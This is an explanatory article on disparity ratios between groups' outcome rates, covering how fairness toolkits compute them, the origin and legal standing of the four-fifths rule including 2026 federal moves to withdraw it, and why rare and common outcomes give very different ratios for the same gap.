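# Disparity ratios and base rates: reading the ratio of outcome rates between two groups

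## What does a disparity ratio compare, and what does it leave out?

A disparity ratio compares how often two groups receive a good outcome, such as a job offer, a loan or a university place. It is the share of one group that gets the outcome divided by the share of the other group that gets it, so a ratio of one means both groups get it equally often. US agencies built a hiring guideline around the ratio in 1978, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to check datasets and predictive models for bias. Depending on the field, it is also called the impact ratio, disparate impact ratio or statistical parity ratio.

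### From counts to a ratio

The calculation needs four counts. Suppose 400 men and 150 women apply to an employer, who shortlists 240 of the men and 45 of the women.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (privileged) | 400 | 240 | 240 / 400 = 60% |
| Women (unprivileged) | 150 | 45 | 45 / 150 = 30% |

A group's outcome rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, which here is a place on the shortlist. Comparing the raw counts, 45 against 240, would mix the effect of the employer's choices with the effect of more men applying. The analyst chooses which group to call privileged, usually the historically favoured one. The label isn't evidence that the group was favoured in this case.

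Write u for the unprivileged group's outcome rate and p for the privileged group's. Then:

Disparity ratio: R = u / p = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

Rate difference: D = p − u = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points

An outcome rate can be a base rate or a selection rate. The base rate is the outcome rate in the recorded data, before any model makes a decision; *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) defines it as a group's percentage of positive outcomes. The selection rate is the outcome rate that a decision procedure or a model produces. For example, a bank's records of which past borrowers repaid give base rates, and a credit model's approvals of new applicants give selection rates. When two groups have the same selection rate, so that R is one and D is zero, the procedure satisfies statistical parity, which some sources call demographic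 parity. Selection rates can later become base rates, as the employer's 60% and 30% would if somebody trained a model on the employer's files.

### What division discards

A ratio of 0.5 means that the unprivileged group's rate is half the privileged group's. It carries no information about what either rate is. Take a scholarship that few applicants win, a shortlist for a job, and an application for an ordinary bank account, with these rates:

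| Setting | Unprivileged rate | Privileged rate | Ratio | Rate difference | Shortfall per 1,000 unprivileged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 1 point | 10 |
| Shortlist | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 30 points | 300 |
| Bank account | 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 45 points | 450 |

The last column shows how many more of 1,000 unprivileged applicants would get the favourable outcome if their group had the privileged group's rate. The number who win the scholarship would rise from 10 to 20, an increase of 10. The number who get a bank account would rise from 450 to 900, an increase of 450. The disparity ratio is the same in all three settings, but the number of people affected differs by up to a factor of 45.

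The ratio alone does not determine the difference between the two rates. Since u = R × p, the rate difference is D = p × (1 − R). When R is 0.5, the difference is half the privileged group's rate, so it can be anywhere from just above zero to 50 percentage points. The ratio together with either group's rate, or with the difference, is enough to recover both rates.

The rate difference ignores the baseline level of risk, and some researchers prefer the ratio for that reason. Rates of 50% and 51% differ by one point, and hardly anybody would call that a disparity. The scholarship rates of 1% and 2% also differ by one point, yet one group is twice as likely to win. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), a theoretical paper on trade-offs in learning systems, raises this objection and concludes that differences under-penalise disparities in rare outcomes. It also points out that the ratio is the same quantity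 as relative risk, the standard comparison in epidemiology. The objection is a good argument against relying on the difference alone, but a reader who has only the ratio of 0.5 still cannot tell a shortfall of 10 people from one of 450.

### How the ratio entered machine learning

*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) traces both measures to 2009 data-mining research by Pedreschi and colleagues, who called the ratio "slift" and the difference "sliftd". The survey reports that the difference was more popular in the field's early years.

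Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) brought the ratio's legal name into computer science in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. In US law, disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Feldman and colleagues gave it a definition that a program can check, under which a dataset has disparate impact if the minority group's rate of the positive outcome, divided by the majority group's rate, is 0.8 or less. They took the 0.8 from the US hiring guideline and noted that their definition ignores statistical significance.

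Their paper uses a square to show the level of the rates, which the ratio leaves out. The unprivileged group's rate runs along one side and the privileged group's rate along the other. All pairs of rates with the same ratio lie on one straight line from the corner where both rates are zero. The scholarship, the shortlist and the bank account are on the same line, with the scholarship almost in the corner.

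Feldman and colleagues wanted to relate the ratio to how well somebody could predict a person's group. Their proof uses a crude rule that looks only at the outcome and assigns everyone who got the favourable outcome to the majority and everyone else to the minority. The rule is wrong for the share of the majority who missed the favourable outcome, 1 − p, and the share of the minority who got it, u. The average of the two error rates is (1 + u − p) / 2, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This gives 49.5% for the scholarship, 35% for the shortlist and 27.5% for the bank account. The ratio is 0.5 in all three settings, but the outcome is nearly useless for guessing group membership in the scholarship case and quite informative in the bank account case. For a ratio of exactly 0.8, the error is 1/2 − u/8. Feldman and colleagues observe that the resulting guarantee becomes empty as u approaches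 zero, so their theorem needs a rate as well as the ratio.

Fairness toolkits, software libraries that compute such measures from tables of people, groups and outcomes, then made the ratio a routine output. The documentation for the open-source toolkit AIF360 lists a function called "disparate_impact", which divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, and another called "statistical_parity_difference", which gives the difference between the same two rates. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of another open-source toolkit, presents both a demographic parity ratio and a demographic parity difference.

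Both toolkits still offer a ratio and a difference, but their developers do not maintain them equally. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, as of June 2026 Fairlearn's latest release was from that month and AIF360's was from April 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also reported both measures in its commercial product, SageMaker Clarify, but closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the bias metrics as "standardized arithmetic" that customers can compute with ordinary data libraries. The division is trivial, but its inputs are much less standardised.

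### Choices behind the number

The value of a disparity ratio depends on which group's rate is the denominator. In the shortlist example, dividing the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's gives 30 / 60 = 0.5, and dividing the other way gives 60 / 30 = 2. Both values describe the same disparity. Likewise, a cut-off of 0.8 in one direction is equivalent to 1.25 in the other, as Feldman and colleagues show when they restate their definition. The two scales look different because ratios below one can only fall between zero and one, while ratios above one have no upper limit.

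Toolkits differ in how they order the two rates. AIF360 always divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so its ratio can be above or below one. Fairlearn divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, so its ratio never exceeds one. According to *Fairness*, the documentation for Oracle's Guardian AI toolkit, that software inverts the ratio where necessary so that it is never below one, and computes a difference unless the user asks for a ratio. A ratio of 1.5 in Oracle's toolkit therefore shows that there is a disparity but not which group is worse off, whereas in AIF360 it means that the unprivileged group does better.

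Tools also differ in sign and terminology. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a disadvantage to the unprivileged group is negative. AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* subtracts in the opposite order, so the same disadvantage is positive. For its *Disparate Impact (DI)* ratio, AWS calls a value below one "positive bias", even though it means that the disfavoured group gets the good outcome less often. The AWS page on DI also gives an example in which 50% of one group and 60% of the other get loans, and reports the ratio as 0.8. The correct figure is 0.83, and the difference matters when 0.8 is the threshold.

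The analyst must also decide which outcome counts as favourable. Žliobaitė makes this a precondition, because there is no discrimination to measure unless some outcome is better than another. In software, the "positive" label, coded as 1, may be the bad outcome. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, computed ratios for models in several domains with the pair of groups fixed in advance. For law graduates, the models predicted who would pass the bar exam, so a ratio below one was unfavourable to the minority group. For loans, they predicted who would default, so a ratio above one was unfavourable.

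The disparity ratio depends on which outcome is counted, and switching the outcome does not simply invert the ratio. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that in COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of criminal defendants in the United States, 52.3% of African-American defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the favourable outcome is not reoffending, the rates are 47.7% and 60.9%, and the disparity ratio is 0.78. Dividing the rates of reoffending gives the adverse ratio, which is the unprivileged group's rate of the unfavourable outcome divided by the privileged group's. Here it is 1.34, whereas the reciprocal of 0.78 is 1.28, so the two ratios carry different information. The rate difference is 13.2 percentage points whichever outcome is counted.

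The ratio of base rates and the ratio of selection rates can also differ greatly for the same people. Barach worked with the Adult dataset, a census extract in which the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000. In the data, 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men have such an income, a ratio of 0.36 and a difference of 19.5 points. Barach trained a standard model on the data, with sex among its inputs, and tested it on people excluded from training. The model's ratio was 0.078 and its difference was 17.0 points, which imply selection rates of about 1.4% for women and 18.4% for men. The model looks several times worse than the data when judged by the ratio, but slightly better when judged by the difference. It predicted a high income for only 12.8% of people, whereas roughly 24% of people in the data have one, so both groups' rates fell.

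Users cannot always tell from the name in a toolkit which of these ratios they are looking at. AIF360 has used "disparate_impact" for a ratio of base rates when the user supplies only a dataset, and for a ratio of selection rates when the user supplies a model's predictions. Oracle's documentation gives "Base Rate" as another name for statistical parity in a model's predictions.

With more than two groups, the analyst also has to choose which groups to compare. Žliobaitė lists three ways to do this, which are to compare every pair of groups, each group with everyone else, or each group with one regular group. After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest disparity and mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative.

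The example data in Fairlearn's guide show how much the result depends on the comparison scheme. A model makes predictions for 18 people in groups a, b and c, and predicts the positive outcome for 3 of 4, 3 of 6 and 4 of 8 of them, so the selection rates are 75%, 50% and 50%. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.67, below the 0.8 line. Feldman and colleagues instead compare each group with a default or majority group. If that is c, the largest, the ratios are 1.5 for a and 1.0 for b, both above 0.8. Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the guide to a toolkit for fairness audits, also has the user pick a reference group, but accepts only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so group a fails because its ratio is too high. Oracle's rule compares each group with the rest of the population, which gives 1.5, 1.17 and 1.2. Its toolkit then reports either their average, 1.29, or their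 maximum, depending on a setting.

Comparing a group with everyone else can hide differences among the other groups. Group b's rate is 50%, against 58% for the rest. That 58% combines a's 75% and c's 50%, so the comparison doesn't show that b's rate equals c's and is far below a's. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection about outcomes with more than two values, such as credit tiers and hospital triage levels. An analyst who compares one category with all the others combined can miss disparities among the combined categories.

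The 18 people in Fairlearn's example also have recorded labels, which are positive for 50% of group a, 83% of group b and 63% of group c. Group a has the lowest rate in the labels but the highest in the predictions, which readers can see only if the rates are listed by group. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.60 for the labels and 0.67 for the predictions, which on its own looks like a small improvement.

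## Where did the four-fifths rule come from, and what standing does it have now?

The 0.8 threshold in Feldman and colleagues' definition and in toolkits such as Aequitas comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 to help decide which employers' hiring tests to examine more closely. Courts have never accepted it as the definition of discrimination, and in 2026 the federal government began to abandon it.

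### From a court case to a number

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time gave applicants written tests, and it was unclear whether these were legal. An employer that gives everyone the same test isn't obviously treating anyone differently, but Raghavan and Kim note in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the tests often had a disparate racial impact on hiring.

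In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court considered an electricity company in North Carolina that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees and neither had a significant relationship to doing the job well. For the diploma, the Court cited 1960 census figures in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, a disparity ratio of 0.35. The ruling meant that a neutral requirement could be illegal because of its effects, but the Court set no threshold for how large those effects had to be.

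The four-fifths rule began in California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of 32 specialists, whose work led to guidelines in October 1972 that included an 80% test. The figure had no statistical derivation; by later accounts, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a test of statistical significance, but they doubted that enforcement staff could run one, so they settled for a ratio that anyone could work out by hand.

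Meanwhile, federal agencies had differing guidelines on testing. In August 1978, four of them adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The four were the Civil Service Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

### What the threshold was for

"Adverse impact" is the Guidelines' term for what courts call disparate impact. Under the Guidelines (EEOC, 1978), a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validating a procedure means showing with evidence that it measures something that matters for the job. For example, a warehouse that gives applicants a lifting test could show that people with higher scores later perform better (criterion-related validity),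 that the test reproduces an important part of the work (content validity), or that it measures a trait the work requires, such as strength (construct validity).

If the lifting test has no adverse impact, the warehouse doesn't need a validity study. If it does, the warehouse needs one, which takes expertise and money. The warehouse should also look for other procedures that would serve it about as well, and use whichever has the least adverse impact.

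The agencies could not investigate every employer. According to Raghavan and Kim, the agencies described the 80% line in 1978 as a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion. It suits that purpose because an official needs only the counts of applicants and hires to apply it. The agencies expressly did not offer it for resolving individual complaints. Employers cared about the line because staying above it usually spared them both an investigation and the cost of a study.

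### The rule clause by clause

The four-fifths rule is set out in one paragraph of federal regulation, 29 CFR 1607.4(D). Under its opening provision, federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below four-fifths, they will "generally" regard it as evidence of adverse impact, and if it is above four-fifths, they generally will not. For the employer who shortlisted 60% of men and 30% of women, the threshold is four-fifths of 60%, or 48%. To reach it, the employer would have had to shortlist 72 of the 150 women instead of 45.

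The reference group here is the one with the highest rate, even if an analyst would label that group unprivileged. The sentence doesn't cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, which Feldman and colleagues' definition counts as disparate impact. Both halves of the sentence include the word "generally", and most of the paragraph is about exceptions, four of which are illustrated by the figures below.

| Situation | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | Position under 1607.4(D) |
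|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, very many applicants | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 0.90 | Can still be adverse impact |
| Employer put women off applying | 11 of 20 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.92 | Can still be adverse impact |
| Large gap, very few applicants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.67 | May not be adverse impact |
| Outreach changed who applied | 70 of 200 (35%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.70 | May not be adverse impact |

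A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. With 20,000 applicants, chance would almost never produce a gap of five percentage points, and 500 more women would have got through at the men's rate. An agency could reasonably pursue that employer despite the ratio of 0.90.

The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. Suppose 200 women would normally have applied, but the employer's conduct discouraged all but 20 of them. The women's selection rate covers only those 20, and the ratio of 0.92 is above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies therefore reserved the right to find adverse impact where an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

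Conversely, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The row with ten women and ten men comes from Raghavan and Kim, who compare that small firm with one that hires 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. Both firms have a ratio of 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have been 0.67 against men. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure's results over a longer period, or at its results when another employer used it in similar circumstances.

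Recruitment can also lower the ratio. In the outreach row, suppose 100 women used to apply and the employer selected 50 of them, the same rate as for men. A recruitment drive then brings in 100 more women with less experience, and the employer selects 20 of those. The women's rate drops from 50% to 35% and the ratio from 1.0 to 0.7, although 20 more women have jobs. The agencies allowed for this by excusing larger differences where special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

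If an employer has not kept the required data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure when a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market.

Under 1607.4(C), the paragraph just before the rule, the agencies apply the ratio to the whole selection process, the "bottom line", before they look at its parts. If the whole process has no adverse impact, they will usually take no action over a single test within it, though they made exceptions for things like height requirements that courts had already found unrelated to the job.

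The Supreme Court took a stricter view in Connecticut v. Teal (1982). A state agency had given candidates for promotion a written test, which 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. It then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, a ratio of 1.7. The Court held that the favourable overall result was no defence to a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test. A plaintiff may therefore rely on a low ratio at one stage of a selection process even when the ratio for the whole process is well above one.

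### What courts do with the ratio

Civil rights groups and private plaintiffs brought most of the cases that shaped disparate-impact law. Suppose several women sue the warehouse over its lifting test.

1. The women must show that the test, as a particular employment practice, causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call this the prima facie case, and it usually rests on statistics.
2. The warehouse must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
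3. If the warehouse succeeds, the women can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparate impact and that it refuses to adopt.

A disparity ratio bears only on the first step of a disparate-impact case, and it must measure the outcomes of the specific practice being challenged. In Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989), the plaintiffs relied on the make-up of a salmon cannery's workforce, where mostly nonwhite employees did the cannery work and mostly white employees held the other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough and required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. It also left plaintiffs with the burden of persuasion when an employer offered a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII and reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion,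 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

None of this statutory text contains the number 0.8. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Supreme Court noted in a footnote that the four-fifths rule had been criticized on technical grounds and had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Federal appeals courts have taken a similar view. The Ninth Circuit wrote in 1985 that the rule was not legally binding, and the Third Circuit wrote in 2010 that it had not been particularly persuasive as a precondition for a prima facie case.

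In the decisions Raghavan and Kim review, some courts accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough for a prima facie case, but others did not, particularly when samples were small. A ratio above 0.8 does not automatically clear an employer either, as the First Circuit's decision in Jones v. City of Boston (2014) illustrates. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact. Courts rely more on significance tests, which measure how easily chance could produce the observed gap. Some judges also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. They may use the four-fifths ratio to decide this, but they often use other measures.

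Raghavan and Kim criticize software developers who treat a ratio above 0.8 as proof of compliance. Case law supports them. A claim over a model with a ratio of 0.85 could still succeed, and an employer could defend a model with a ratio of 0.7 by showing that it predicts job performance. They also note that a court uses the statistics to examine decisions an employer has already made, while a developer who adopts 0.8 as a target is shaping decisions in advance.

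Their article describes a 2023 EEOC document as recent, so it predates the federal actions of 2026. In that document, the EEOC reminded employers who use algorithms that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb and does not replace a significance test. In 2026 the agency was preparing to rescind the Guidelines.

### The constitutional challenge of June 2026

The change of direction began in April 2025 with an executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from civil rights enforcement. The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases a month later, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency had interpreted them. The department's Office of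 Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, replied on 9 June that they were not.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so. An employer who faces liability for unequal results has a reason to change them, and the most direct way is to take race into account. The Office concludes that if liability depends on effects alone, without regard to likely intent, the government indirectly causes racial discrimination.

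Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination under Title VII, since the city had no strong basis to think it would have lost such a suit. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional, but Justice Scalia wrote separately that it would have to sooner or later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, presents the opinion as a sign that the Court will have to decide soon.

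The Office objects to the duty that an adverse impact triggers. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related validity study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity, and calls the requirements overbearing. It also objects that employers must find out which part of their process caused a disparity, when the statute puts that burden on the plaintiff. The Office does not discuss the 80% line, but the line illustrates the worry about incentives. The employer in the shortlist example could reach it by adding 27 women, whatever their qualifications, and so avoid paying for a study.

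The Office proposes to save Title VII, rather than declare it void, by reading each step of a case more narrowly. Plaintiffs would need firm proof from the outset that the practice caused the disparity and that no outside factor did. Employers would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. Any alternative would have to work equally well for the employer, taking cost into account. Under this reading, statistics such as a disparity ratio would help a plaintiff only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose.

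### The case against the opinion

Opponents deny that employers were ever liable for effects alone. In its reply, *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, points to the three steps of a case, in which an employer who can justify a practice wins unless there is a less harmful alternative. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, also stresses that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and that it protects workers of every race and sex.

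The wording of the Guidelines supports the opponents on this point, because a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory only if the employer has not validated it. The Office's best reply is that validation is too demanding for many employers to realistically manage. That difficulty would be a reason to simplify the validation rules, but it does not by itself show that liability must depend on likely intent.

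The two sides also read Griggs differently. The Office treats it as a case about concealed intent, noting that Duke Power introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. That reading is hard to reconcile with the history. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not just the motivation. As the National Women's Law Center emphasises, Congress then added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

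Recent decisions give the Office stronger support. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026), it limited a results-based part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office wants the same approach for Title VII. Burrows replies that Callais was about a state that deliberately drew an electoral district by race, not about race-neutral employment rules. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Callais approach applies to Title VII.

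How employers respond to the threat of liability is also a factual question. Burrows writes that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the law forces employers to favour some groups. The Office relies on court decisions and legal scholarship, not on data about employers' behaviour. Ricci shows that at least one employer reacted in the way the Office fears, but employers can also respond by dropping a bad test. Burrows cites a case that the EEOC resolved in 2021, in which a trucking company had rejected women drivers because of a test it could not show was job-related. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. An employer could raise the ratio to 0.8 either by removing such a test or by adding candidates by race or sex, and an official who sees only the ratio cannot tell which the employer did.

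### The withdrawal so far

An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not change a statute or overrule a court. Epstein Becker Green describes this one as binding only on the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Women's Law Center describes it as affecting executive agencies with enforcement powers more generally. Epstein Becker Green reported in the summer of 2026 that no court had yet considered the Office's new reading.

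The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, acted on the opinion within two months by issuing an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a law firm's summary, gives the effective date as 31 July and describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, but OPM's regulations no longer refer them to the Guidelines for how to do this. OPM took comments for 60 days before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

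The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The agency listed the rescission of the interpretive part, which includes the methods of validation, as a final rule projected for November 2026 and effective in January 2027. It had not opened that rule to public comment. For the recordkeeping part, which covers the data employers need to compute selection rates by race and sex, it planned a proposal with a public comment period.

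The treatment differs because the agency's powers are limited. The EEOC notes in the statement accompanying its 2026 agenda that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule is none of these, so it only ever described how the agencies would use their discretion.

By 20 October 2026 the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have come out by 5 December. Until one takes effect, 1607.4(D) remains in the regulations, although the EEOC has little use for it because it no longer pursues disparate-impact cases.

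Recordkeeping duties also continue for now. On 24 June, the White House office that reviews regulations renewed its approval of the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirement, without changes, through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. This was two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional. The renewal does not prevent the EEOC from rescinding the requirement earlier.

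### What a rescission would leave in place

Title VII would still contain disparate-impact liability, and private plaintiffs could still sue under it. Losing the 80% line would make little difference to them, because courts did not require it and have long used other statistics. Watson, the appeal court decisions and the three steps of a case would stand unless courts or Congress changed them. According to the EEOC's summary of its plan, other agencies could interpret and apply the Guidelines as before.

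Employers would arguably lose more. National Law Review describes the validation rules as a safe harbour, an accepted way for an employer to show that a test was justified. After a rescission, employers would still need to justify their tests but would have no official instructions for doing so. Courts may still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive, since these draw on decades of research and case law, but this is uncertain. National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records.

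The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2025), whose members design and validate selection tests, made a broader case for the Guidelines in December 2025. It warned that without them, "merit" could come to mean whatever individual managers think it means. It also cited research in which well-designed, validated procedures raised productivity by 20 to 50%. That research supports using validated tests, but it doesn't measure how many employers would stop validating theirs if the Guidelines disappeared. SIOP's members also have a professional interest in whether the Guidelines survive.

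State law would continue to apply, and some states are expanding it. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey broadened disparate-impact liability in December 2025, that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to codify it, and that California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it. Like Title VII, state law can recognise disparate impact without adopting the 80% line. Local rules can also use the ratio without making 0.8 a pass mark, as New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools does.

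## Why does the same gap produce different ratios when an outcome is rare and when it is common?

The disparity ratio divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's rate, so the same gap lowers the ratio more when the outcome is rare. If the privileged group's rate is 90%, a gap of one percentage point gives a ratio of 89/90, or about 0.99. If that rate is 2%, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.5. The four-fifths rule applies the same threshold of 0.8 to every selection procedure, whatever share of applicants the employer accepts.

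### From a gap to a ratio

As before, u and p are the unprivileged and privileged groups' rates, R is their ratio and D is their difference, so that D = p × (1 − R). Rearranging this gives the ratio that a known gap produces:

R = 1 − D / p

| Privileged group's rate | Ratio when the gap is 1 point | Gap at which the ratio is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 18 points |
| 50% | 0.98 | 10 points |
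| 20% | 0.95 | 4 points |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2 points |
| 5% | 0.80 | 1 point |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.4 points |

The last column comes from setting R to 0.8, which makes D a fifth of p. The rule therefore allows a gap of 18 points when the privileged group's rate is 90%, but only 0.4 points when it is 2%. Among 1,000 unprivileged applicants, those gaps are shortfalls of 180 people and 4 people.

Whether this is a defect depends on what should count as the same disparity. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that doubling everyone's health risk changes the difference between two groups but not the ratio, while raising everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points changes the ratio but not the difference. With success rates of 1% and 2%, doubling both gives 2% and 4%, and the ratio is still 0.5. Adding ten percentage points to both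 gives 11% and 12%, and the ratio becomes 0.92.

### Values the ratio cannot take

No group's rate can exceed 100%, so for a given u, the ratio u / p is lowest when p is 100%, and then it equals u. If 85% of women pass a test, the ratio is at least 0.85 even if every man passes. If a group's own rate is 80% or more, its ratio therefore can't fall below the four-fifths threshold.

This matters for procedures that most people pass. Suppose a background check clears 99% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants. It rejects Black applicants 18 times as often as white applicants, but the ratio of the clearance rates is 0.83.

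Some analysts divide the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, which gives the ratio a ceiling of 1 / u instead of a floor. Chao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, calculate that the ceiling is 10 when the baseline rate is 10%, 2 when it is 50% and 1.25 when it is 80%. A ratio of 50 is possible only if the baseline rate is 2% or less.

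The very large ratios in medicine come from rare outcomes. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, reported age-adjusted death rates from lung cancer of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 for people who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. The ratio is about 24, but the difference is only 0.16 percentage points. A procedure that accepts half of the worse-off group can't produce a ratio above 2, however unfair it is, because the other group's acceptance rate can't exceed 100%.

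The overall rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If half of all children live in rich households, half live in poor ones and 90% are immunised overall, the most unequal split possible is 100% against 80%, so the rich-to-poor ratio cannot exceed 1.25. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) call low ratios at high overall rates "a *necessity*, not an accomplishment" in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compared rich and poor households in 43 low- and middle-income countries on child deaths, immunisation and care during pregnancy and birth.

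The Brazilian figures show how rarity changes the ratio. Most births in Brazil had a skilled attendant, and the richest fifth of women were 1.38 times as likely as the poorest fifth to have one. The poorest fifth were more than 20 times as likely as the richest fifth to give birth without one. The gap in percentage points is the same for both outcomes.

These limits explain only part of what Houweling and colleagues observed. Ratios tended to be lower where the overall rate was 40% than where it was 10%, although any ratio is mathematically possible at both levels. The ratio can also be small when an outcome is rare. In Kazakhstan, 48 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, a comparatively low rate among these countries, and the ratio between poor and rich was 1.01.

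*Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found a similar pattern in vaccination across 92 countries. It examined the share of children who received three doses of a diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, and the share who received none. Relative inequality varied more between countries for the share with no doses. The paper attributes this to small denominators, which make any change in the numerator a large relative change.

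### A selective employer and a lenient one

Raghavan and Kim use two hypothetical hiring processes to show how the four-fifths rule treats selectivity.

| Process | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Ratio | Gap | Shortfall per 1,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly selective | 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.5 points | 5 |
| Less selective | 90% | 73% | 0.81 | 17 points | 170 |

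The selective process fails the rule and the lenient one passes, although the lenient one has a gap 34 times as large. The selective employer would reach a ratio of 0.8 by hiring 16 of every 1,000 Black applicants instead of 15. The lenient employer could hire ten fewer of every 1,000 Black applicants and still have a ratio of 0.8.

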